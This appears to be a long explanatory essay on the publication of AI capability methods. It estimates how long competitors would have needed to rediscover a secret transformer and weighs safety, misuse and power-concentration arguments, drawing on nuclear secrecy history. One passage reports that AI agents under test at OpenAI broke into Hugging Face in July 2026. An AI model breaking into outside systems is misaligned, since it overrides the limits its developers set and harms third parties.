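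| ConvS2S | Facebook | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| MoE | Google | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | Google | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, larger | Google | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On the German test, the base transformer beat Facebook's system by 2.1 points with about a third of the computation. A group that tried the design would have had enough computing power to run the experiment, and would have noticed such a large gain. On the French test, it lost to Facebook's system, though Facebook used about 45 times as much computation.

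Three of the four earlier systems in the table came from Google or DeepMind. Baidu also had a strong system, but only for French. So outside Google, only a few groups had both the skill and the interest to make this discovery in translation, although researchers working on other tasks might also have made it.

Some evidence also points against a quick rediscovery. Nearly three years passed between Bahdanau's paper and the first translation system that relied on attention alone, and even Google's team was surprised that the model improved when they removed other parts. Facebook might also have been content with convolutions. In 2019 its researchers published an improved convolutional system that scored 29.7 on the same German test, slightly higher than their best transformer. Translation alone might therefore not have forced anyone to switch.

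### Schmidhuber's claim to have been first

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argues that he published the transformer's central operation in the early 1990s under the name "fast weights". *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) works out how close fast weights are to that operation.

In an ordinary network the weights stay the same after training. Schmidhuber used two networks. The first has fixed weights, and for each new input it changes the weights of the second, which serve as a short-term memory. In the version from 1991, the first network turns input number i, written xᵢ, into two vectors, aᵢ and bᵢ. The fast weights Wᵢ and the output yᵢ are then:

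Wᵢ = σ(Wᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ ⊗ bᵢ)

yᵢ = Wᵢ xᵢ

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other to get a grid of numbers. The network adds this grid to the old fast weights and applies a simple function, σ, to the sum.

Schlag and colleagues then take the attention of a decoder, with its keys k, values v and queries q, and remove the softmax. What remains is:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ ⊗ kᵢ

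yᵢ = Wᵢ qᵢ

We can check this with the three words "the tired cat" from the earlier example. The query for "cat" was (1, 2, 0, 1), and its scores were 0 for "the", 4 for "tired" and 2 for "cat". Without scaling or softmax, attention simply multiplies each value by its score and adds the results:

0 × (1, 1) + 4 × (0, 10) + 2 × (10, 0) = (20, 40)

The fast-weight method gets the same answer without calculating these scores. It adds the three grids of values and keys into one grid with the rows (0, 10, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 1, 0), then multiplies each row by the query to get 20 and 40.

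Leaving out the softmax matters, however. With the softmax, the shares add up to 1, so the output stayed at about (2.5, 6.7) and would not keep growing as the text got longer. The 1991 network also had no separate query. Unless σ leaves its input unchanged, each step has to wait for the one before, which rules out the transformer's fast parallel training.

Another difference is that a transformer keeps the key and value of every earlier token, while the fast weights combine them all in one grid of fixed size. Schlag and colleagues point out that such a grid can keep only as many associations fully separate as a key has entries. With the 64-entry keys of the 2017 model, the limit would be 64 associations per head, even if the text has thousands of tokens.

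So Schmidhuber has a good claim to an early form of one operation, but not to the whole transformer, which also needed multiple heads, feed-forward networks and a demonstration that the combination worked. He co-wrote the paper that supports his claim, but others had seen the connection before him. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Jimmy Ba and colleagues showed in 2016 that attention without normalisation is equivalent to the fast weights of the 1990s.

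The basic idea was available for 26 years and nobody made a transformer out of it, even after Ba's paper, which suggests that the remaining steps were not obvious. But for most of that time nobody had the processors or the data to show that the idea was worth pursuing. Researchers had both by 2017, so the earlier delay is weak evidence of how long rediscovery would have taken if Google had kept the transformer secret.

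### How much computation the design saved

To estimate how far language models would have fallen behind if nobody had rediscovered the transformer, researchers usually measure how much more computation older designs need to predict text as well as a transformer does.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected published results for about 230 models, of which 103 were transformers. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its amount of training text, its year of publication and whether it is a transformer. They estimated that using a transformer lowers the loss by 4.6%, and that getting the same reduction from more computation instead would take about 7.2 times as much (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7).

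They also estimated that better methods of all kinds halve the computation needed for a given performance every 8.4 months. This lets us convert the saving into time. A factor of 7.2 is log₂(7.2), or 2.85 halvings, so:

2.85 × 8.4 months ≈ 24 months

Without the transformer, other improvements would have needed about two years to save as much computation, or between 14 and 46 months at the ends of the confidence interval. This assumes that they would have come at the usual rate, which was itself partly due to the transformer. When Ho and colleagues tried to estimate the rate from the other models alone, they got 8.8 months, but the data were too noisy to show any progress at all.

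Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, got a much higher figure from experiments. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and measured how quickly each improved with more computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Because the gap kept widening, they estimated a roughly 77-fold saving in computation for the larger models of 2017. For those of 2023, they estimated a 352-fold saving from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer. That would be 72% of the progress in methods they could account for since 2012, measured on a logarithmic scale.

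At roughly the computing budget where Gundlach and colleagues get 352, the method of Ho and colleagues gives 6.6. (Gundlach and colleagues credit the earlier paper with an estimate of 60. This may come from another version, or from the figure of 61 that Ho and colleagues quote from a comparison of translation systems by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown.)

The difference arises mainly because Ho and colleagues assumed the transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every model size. If its advantage grows with size, their method averages large gains in big models with small gains in little ones. They also did not adjust for text length, and LSTMs do worst on long texts.

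The higher figure, 352, has problems too. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, about a quarter as many as GPT-1, so the figure is extrapolated far beyond the data, and a small error in the slope would change it greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale up transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues admit that better settings might shrink the gap.

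More importantly, they compared the transformer with the LSTMs people used before 2017. If the transformer had stayed secret, thousands of researchers would have kept working on its competitors. They might have found something like the xLSTM, an improved LSTM that the original's co-inventor Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues published in 2024. Ho and colleagues compared transformers with every other design in their collection, including some later ones, which is closer to the comparison we need. The relevant value probably lies between the two estimates.

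Gundlach and colleagues found that, apart from a better balance between model size and training text, most other improvements up to 2023 were small and together cut the computing power needed by a factor of only about 2.6. If they are right, other methods could not have made up for the transformer in two years, or even in ten. Developers would have had to buy more computing power instead. Computing budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so making up a factor of 7.2 would have taken 17 months of growth, and a factor of 352 just over four years.

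These delays assume that nobody ever rediscovers the transformer, so they show how much losing it would have mattered, not how long secrecy would have lasted. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a method whose advantage grows with size can look unimpressive in a small test. A university group that tried self-attention in a tiny language model might therefore have seen little benefit and moved on. Rediscovery was much more likely in translation, where the advantage was already clear with eight GPUs.

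### How quickly others copied GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3's design and settings in May 2020 but did not release the weights or the training code. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied what happened next. He looked closely at nine models, including GPT-3, and drew on interviews or emails with about 30 experts.

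DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but didn't announce it for another year. The first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, which came out 23 months after the paper and was about 2% less accurate on average. EleutherAI, an independent group of volunteers, also tried to copy GPT-3, using free computing from a cloud company, but only got as far as a model with 20 billion weights.

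The main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by the difficulty of finding people who could train such large models. Both became easier to overcome, partly because of better GPUs and partly because of free software. Cottier made these estimates:

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
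| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

By comparison, the details that OpenAI published or withheld made only a modest difference. Cottier thinks that knowing all the settings of such a model saves about 8% of the computing needed to copy it, which would be about half a million dollars for a project like Meta's. The lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. The lack of a ready dataset, and of code to make one, delayed EleutherAI by another month.

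DeepMind and Google already had the computers, engineers and data. Cottier believes they lacked the knowledge that such models were so useful and improved so predictably with size, and that they got it simply from seeing GPT-3 succeed. He may exaggerate this a little, since Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that colleagues there had begun building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 gave them an extra push.

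Cottier also estimated that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws behind it, another group would have discovered one or the other in about six months, with a 90% chance that it would have taken between one and 18 months. This is the closest thing to a direct estimate of rediscovery for any language model, but it is an informed guess. He says that many of his conclusions rest on arguments and intuitions because hard evidence is scarce, and that all his cases come from one narrow field.

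The transformer differed from GPT-3 in ways that push the estimate in opposite directions. Training a transformer was cheap, whereas cost was the largest obstacle to copying GPT-3. But building a bigger model was an obvious thing to try in 2020, and several companies were already doing it. In 2017, by contrast, researchers had many possible replacements for recurrence and learned from the paper which one worked.

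### A method OpenAI kept secret

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model, GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good attempts, and that results kept improving with more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not describe the algorithm or the data. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason.

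DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model about ten weeks after o1, and the full version, R1, after a little over four months, on 20 January 2025. It published the weights and a paper on the method. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later gave more details in *Nature*.

They started with DeepSeek's existing language model, V3, before anyone had trained it to answer questions, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. These were mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. The model had to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but nobody showed it how to reason. For each problem it produced 16 attempts, and each attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and another for following the required format. The algorithm, called GRPO, then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

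Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all 16 rewards. Suppose every attempt follows the format and four are correct, so we can count each correct attempt's reward as 1 and the others as 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing about the answer, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

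*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own version of the paper, reports that this training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. During training, the share of AIME problems the model solved rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches when it got stuck.

This first model, R1-Zero, mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and was poor at ordinary writing. DeepSeek therefore started again from V3 and trained R1 in four stages. The table shows the score after each stage on the AIME and on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model answers everyday requests.

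| Model | AIME | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1 after fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on a broader set of examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on problems of all kinds | 79.8 | 87.6 |

For the broader set, DeepSeek had the model write many answers, kept the best and added material that didn't involve reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the total as about 800,000 samples. The extra work made R1 much more useful than R1-Zero, but hardly any better at mathematics.

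### Did it help to know that o1 existed?

Competitors learned from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning worked, that it kept working with more computation, and roughly how good the result could be. That would have saved DeepSeek months of work on other approaches. Several companies caught up at about the same time, which also suggests a common cause. Alibaba released a reasoning model in November 2024 and Google in December, and Moonshot AI presented one in the same week as DeepSeek's R1.

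But DeepSeek had already published the training algorithm GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on solving mathematical problems. GRPO simplified an algorithm that OpenAI had published in 2017. DeepSeek might well have developed R1 without o1, only later.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice called distillation, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" but did not describe it, Fortune (2025) reports. Entrepreneur also quotes Yann LeCun of Meta, who a few days before these accusations had credited DeepSeek with adding new ideas to other people's published work.

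DeepSeek's researchers told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The researchers acknowledged that V3 had learned from web pages, some of which would contain text written by other companies' models. Since DeepSeek did not publish its training data, outsiders cannot fully check the claim about R1. The referee Lewis Tunstall, of Hugging Face, could not be certain it was true, but said that other labs' attempts to repeat the method suggested that it worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

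The scores support him. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and gave it no examples of reasoning at this stage, yet it did almost as well on the AIME as the final model. V3 may have learned from some of OpenAI's text earlier, but it could solve only 15.6% of the problems before the reinforcement learning began. Because OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, DeepSeek could not easily have copied it. Distillation may have made V3 a better starting point, but it probably doesn't explain most of R1's improvement.

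Knowing about o1 was therefore probably the main thing DeepSeek got from OpenAI in those four months, but this was useful only to a company that already had a strong language model, a suitable algorithm and enough GPUs. Scientific American reports that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3.

A secret transformer would have given competitors a much weaker hint. Users of Google Translate might have noticed that it had improved, but not that Google had stopped using recurrence. If Google had also announced that attention alone was enough, a group like Facebook's could probably have built its own version in a few months. To keep its advantage longer, Google would have had to hide the idea as well as the details.

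### How far behind open-weight models are now

Open-weight models still lag behind the leading closed ones, whose methods are mostly secret. Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (September 2026). The best open-weight model that month was apparently Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scored 46.3 by Xiaomi's own account (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, September 2026).

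A gap of about 12 points is substantial. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is also closed, scored 53 in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (September 2026), only five points below Claude. But we can't tell from these scores how many months the gap represents, or how much of it is due to secrecy. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy, so they might be behind even if they knew everything that Anthropic and OpenAI know.

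### How long the delay would have been, and who would have led

Google would have had difficulty keeping the transformer completely secret, because the inventors began to leave the company in 2017. It would also have had to give up the patent, because patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing. The first filing for the transformer was in May 2017, so a description of the design would otherwise have become public in late November 2018, about 17 months after the preprint appeared.

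If Google had kept the transformer secret, someone else would probably have found a similar design six months to two years later, and about a year seems most likely. Six months would fit Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 and how close Facebook was. Two years would require Facebook and everyone else to keep improving convolutions or recurrent networks while overlooking an experiment that needed few resources. That is possible, because people had overlooked it since 2014, but by 2017 more groups were trying to replace recurrence and they had better hardware.

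The delay to a model like GPT-3 might have been shorter, because computers would have kept improving and a lab that got the transformer in 2018 could have trained a larger one straight away. But OpenAI would still have needed time to learn how to train it and to discover how performance grows with size. A reasonable guess is a delay of several months to a year and a half.

It is much harder to say whether the same labs would have led. OpenAI already planned to train ever larger language models. If Facebook had found the transformer, it would almost certainly have published it, and OpenAI could have continued with that plan. But OpenAI was short of money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, five months after GPT-2. With a year's delay, OpenAI would have had no GPT-2 to show, and Microsoft might have offered less or nothing. Anthropic's founders learned to train very large models by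 working on GPT-3, so their company would have started later, if at all.

Google would have had the transformer to itself for about a year. It is unclear whether that would have put the company ahead, since it made little use of the head start it actually had. Secrecy would have helped Google only if its managers had also decided to spend heavily on language models before anyone else had shown they were worth the money.

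## Should methods that make AI more capable be published?

People disagree about whether a lab today should publish a method like the transformer, mainly because they disagree about the value of a year's head start. Some think a lab needs the time to make its systems safe. Others expect the lab to use the time to gain power, or doubt that the method would stay secret for a year.

### Time for safety work

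In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if labs released their code and published their ideas as quickly as they could. He thought this would be mostly good in the near term, because any number of people can use an algorithm at once and researchers would waste less effort solving the same problem twice.

Bostrom was more worried about later systems, which might match or exceed human abilities. He cared more about how close the competitors would be than about the pace of research, which he thought a little more openness would change only modestly. If all labs know the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so several may reach the same point at nearly the same time.

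Suppose a lab has built a very capable system but needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling it. If the lab is a year ahead, it can finish this work and still be first, but if it is only two months ahead, it must either skip the work or let a competitor that may be less careful overtake it. A safety measure that makes the system much slower creates the same problem.

More competitors also make it more likely that at least one will be reckless. If each lab had an independent 10% chance (an invented figure) of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one of n labs would do so would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 19% for two labs and 65% for ten.

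Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a similar argument to call for much stricter secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He assumed that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 each year. Keeping methods secret for two years would then be worth a tenfold increase in computing power, and keeping them secret for four years would be worth a hundredfold increase. He argued that a lab with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months on safety research at the critical moment, while a lab with a lead of one or two months would have "no room at all to get safety right".

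Aschenbrenner thought labs could keep such secrets if they tried. Probably only dozens of people at a lab need to know exactly how a new method works, and trading firms protect ideas that an employee could pass on in an hour's conversation. By 2024 the leading labs had mostly stopped publishing their best methods, so he worried mainly about spies and careless talk. The tighter security he wanted and expected has not followed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the forecasts with later events and found commercial deals and looser export controls instead.

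He was probably right that a single method can be worth that much. Estimates of how much computation the transformer saved range from about sevenfold to several hundredfold. He also expected American labs to be years ahead if they guarded their secrets, which is more doubtful, because DeepSeek released a model comparable to o1 in about four months even though OpenAI had hidden o1's method.

A lead also makes people safer only if the lab that has it uses it for safety. Anthropic did this in 2022, when it held back the first Claude. Other labs might use the time to extend their lead instead.

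Close competitors can pause too, at least briefly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the software company Hugging Face. Sam Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and that both companies endorsed it within hours. Some people in the industry thought the letter had led directly to recent training pauses at the two companies.

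The signatories asked for a slower race. A few labs can agree to slow down only while nobody outside the agreement is about to catch up, and published methods make catching up easier. Anyone who wants a coordinated slowdown therefore has a reason to keep new methods private, even if every lab in the agreement is careful.

### A software flaw and a training method

A published method might also help people who want to do harm. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publication helps attackers more than it helps defenders. They noticed that both sides in the dispute over GPT-2's staged release had borrowed arguments from computer security, and they thought these arguments often fail for AI.

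Suppose someone finds a flaw in a web browser that lets a malicious page take over a computer. Attackers may well find it too, because software flaws are usually easier to find than scientific discoveries. Once told of the flaw, the browser's developer can often write a fix and send it to every user within weeks. Publishing the flaw after the fix is out does little harm and helps other programmers avoid the same mistake.

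If a lab discovers how to train an equally good language model with a tenth of the computing power, there is no flaw for anyone to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can send out an update to change that.

| | Flaw in a browser | Cheaper way to train a language model |
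|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it themselves? | Often | Only the most capable ones |
| What else do they need? | Sometimes only a short program | Data, engineers and a lot of computing power |
| Can defenders remove the weakness? | Usually, within weeks | Rarely, because it lies in how people deal with each other |
| How does the solution spread? | Through automatic updates | Through slow changes in habits and institutions |

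Defenders can use a better training method too, for example to build programs that detect machine-written text. But large defenders such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and are among the most likely to discover the method on their own. Attackers can also train their models to evade a detector.

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have discovered it. For a model's weights, this zone includes small groups that cannot afford to train a model. For a training method, it consists mostly of companies and governments with a lot of computing power. A petty criminal benefits later, when one of these companies or governments releases a model or sells access to it.

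Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not consider how publication affects races between labs or countries, or weigh its benefits for science and the economy. These benefits were large for the transformer, which researchers outside Google have used to recognise speech and predict the shapes of proteins, among many other things. Publishing a result can therefore be worthwhile even if it harms security.

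They also told researchers to ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead which decision they would want everyone in the field to make. Google could have used that argument to justify publishing the transformer, and so could Facebook if it had developed the transformer first. A common rule would prevent both from reasoning this way. But a lab that follows the rule alone may give up the credit for a discovery and delay its spread by only a few months.

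### Who would control AI

Many supporters of openness think the greatest danger is that a few companies will control AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told *Time* in 2024 that he considered this concentration of power a bigger danger than anything else about AI. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and thought they would need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need different newspapers.

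People who worry about AI catastrophe have often feared concentrated power too. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create very capable AI and choose its values. Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits. But he pointed out that if everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more, so influence goes to those who are already rich or powerful.

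Publishing the transformer helped turn one company's method into the basis of perhaps a dozen serious competitors in the United States, China and Europe. That is much better than a monopoly if you fear concentrated power. But universities and small companies still can't train the most capable models, even with access to the published research.

Openness also lets outsiders check a lab's work. Bostrom thought this might help safety research more than capabilities research. A lab soon finds out if its model can't solve mathematics problems, but it can fool itself for much longer about whether the model is safe. Outsiders who don't profit from the model may notice problems its developers would prefer to overlook. But for most of these checks, they need access to the model more than knowledge of how to train a better one.

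EleutherAI, the volunteer group that tried to copy GPT-3, made a similar argument for releasing large models. Its co-founder Connor Leahy wrote in 2021 that researchers without much money needed such models to study their safety. He added that nearly all the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because other companies then knew that such a model was worth building. This is a good argument for releasing a model once the method is public, but it suggests that publishing the method was the more dangerous step.

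Leahy now campaigns for strict limits on the development of very capable AI. Another co-founder, Leo Gao, joined OpenAI and signed "Pacing the Frontier". Axios quotes him comparing a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and writing, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." LeCun expects no such explosion from language models. Someone who agrees with him has much less reason to fear a published method and can reasonably worry more about monopolies.

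Bostrom discussed a compromise in which labs publish now and stop when AI becomes more dangerous. Methods published early would probably have spread anyway by the time they mattered most, so openness would do little harm at first. But if a lab reserves the right to stop publishing, its present openness cannot assure others that it will share advanced AI later. OpenAI followed this plan almost exactly. Sutskever's 2016 email shows that OpenAI's leaders knew they might stop sharing their research, but outsiders could easily take the company's name as a promise to keep sharing it.

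### The physicists who stopped publishing

People who favour secrecy often cite the physicists who held back their work on nuclear fission. In January 1939 physicists in America learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one neutron, it might start a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results to themselves. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that they had both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

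Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris in February, but Joliot's group did not reply, and in March it reported that fission releases neutrons. In an interview on the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II* page, Lew Kowarski, a member of the group, later called its exchange of results with Fermi before the war "a kind of collaboration by publication".

Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing independently. They delayed their papers while Szilard's friends sent telegrams proposing a pact. Under the pact, physicists would still send papers to journals to prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them. Manuscripts would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised their support.

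In April, Joliot refused to join the pact. Henry Smyth wrote in the American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (1945), that a letter published in an American journal had apparently put him off. Weart traced the problem to news releases, one of which wrongly reported that Americans had already announced the French discovery. Joliot also disliked secrecy in principle and doubted that everyone would keep to the pact. And he needed money to develop nuclear power, which he might not get if others published first.

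On 22 April his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The true number is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. Only the groups in Paris and New York had been doing this kind of experiment, and one refusal was enough to end the pact.

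Szilard had more success in 1940. He withheld his own calculations for a reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper on how a reactor could produce a new element, later named plutonium, for use in bombs. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but he eventually kept it secret.

In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not seen its connection with fission. After protests from as far away as Britain, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journals to send him papers on uranium before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless papers for publication and circulated the others to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates. Physicists ran the scheme themselves,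 18 months before the United States entered the war.

Fermi's carbon measurement is the main historical evidence in Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. The choice was mainly between graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and Germany relied on heavy water. Aschenbrenner argues that Fermi's result would have corrected Bothe's mistake, and that withholding it therefore helped doom the German project.

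Park, Herzele and Koeth make this very doubtful in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that German graphite really was unsuitable. Its impurities absorbed as many neutrons as 6.6 parts per million of boron would, compared with 1.4 for the purest American graphite. American physicists had found an unusually pure raw material in Pennsylvania and could take over factories to process it. Germany didn't have enough coke, the raw material for graphite, even for its steel industry.

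Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within a few months of Bothe's experiment. The German army knew about the impurities when it reviewed the project in 1942, but thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Fermi's paper might have encouraged the Germans to keep looking for purer carbon, but they would still have had to obtain it.

The Germans had other reasons for not building a bomb. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* summarises the historian Mark Walker's explanation that German officials and scientists did not believe anyone could develop one in time for the war. Wellerstein (2013) also warns in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that Germany's failure is not strong evidence that American secrecy worked.

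Secrecy did not stop other people from having the same ideas. In July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote his paper, the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested a very similar route to a bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals no longer printed work on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

Breit's committee shows that scientists can agree to stop publishing without a government forcing them. They did so while Germany was conquering France, and they knew which weapon they feared. The effect of Joliot's publication is easier to trace than the effect of anything the Americans later withheld, which suggests that timing matters a great deal. By the time most physicists agreed with Szilard, several governments already knew that a chain reaction was worth investigating.

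### When AI systems do part of the research

AI systems now do some of the work of the researchers who read and write these papers. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI models produce most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

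These figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude and used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%. Writing code is also a smaller achievement than having the idea for the transformer. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security.

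A published method is easier to use now than it was in 2017. People who tried to copy the transformer had to work out settings that the paper left out, and a coding model can now do much of that work. Publishing a paper without its code therefore does less to limit who can use the method.

It is harder to say how automating AI research would affect secrecy. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* (2023), Davidson guessed that software improvements had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years. He thought that fully automating AI research might make these improvements come ten times faster, unless obstacles such as diminishing returns prevented it.

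A method that competitors would need 12 months to rediscover today will take them about five weeks if research becomes ten times faster at every lab. In those five weeks the leading lab can do as much research as it now does in a year, so its technical lead stays the same. But five weeks is very little time for a government to respond or for outsiders to test the system, because their work doesn't become ten times faster.

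If only the leading lab has automated researchers, its competitors will still need 12 months to reach its current level. In that time, the lab can make as much progress as would take ten years at today's pace. Keeping the method secret would then give it an enormous advantage. People who trust the lab would welcome this, but it would alarm anyone who fears a monopoly.

Both situations are simplified extremes. Experiments will still need computers, and nobody can quickly get ten times as many. The leading labs all have capable coding models, so they are closer to the first situation when compared with each other, but they may be closer to the second when compared with a university that cannot afford to run thousands of AI agents.

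### What the proposals would have done to the transformer paper

Most proposals for new publication norms would have made little difference to the transformer's publication. Google reviewed research for possible abuse by 2019, according to a policy that Whittlestone and Ovadya quote. Its reviewers considered the likely benefits and harms, how unusual the work was, and whether anything could reduce the risk. A reviewer applying this policy in 2017 would have seen the transformer as a better way to translate sentences into German and approved the paper.

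Shevlane and Dafoe recommend a more demanding review, in which researchers judge the family of models that may grow out of a paper instead of the paper's own results. A reviewer might then have noticed that the team planned to use the transformer for images, audio and video. But to predict GPT-3, the reviewer would also have had to guess that a much larger version could learn tasks nobody had trained it to do. In June 2017, the best public hint of this was probably OpenAI's experiment with Amazon reviews.

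A fixed delay doesn't require anyone to foresee a paper's effects. If a six-month embargo like the one DeepMind has reportedly used had applied to the transformer paper, OpenAI might have published GPT-1 around the end of 2018 instead of in June. But nobody in 2017 knew what to prepare for, unlike a software developer who is given time to fix a known flaw before it is disclosed. The delay would have given Google six more months to use the transformer in its own products, probably with no benefit to the public.

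Structured access suits a finished model because people can use the model through a service without learning how it works. Google could have let everyone use a transformer to translate text, or trained translation models for customers on their own data, without publishing the design. OpenAI could not have built GPT-1 through such a service, because it needed to change the design and train the model for a different purpose. Offering only structured access to a method is therefore close to keeping it a trade secret.

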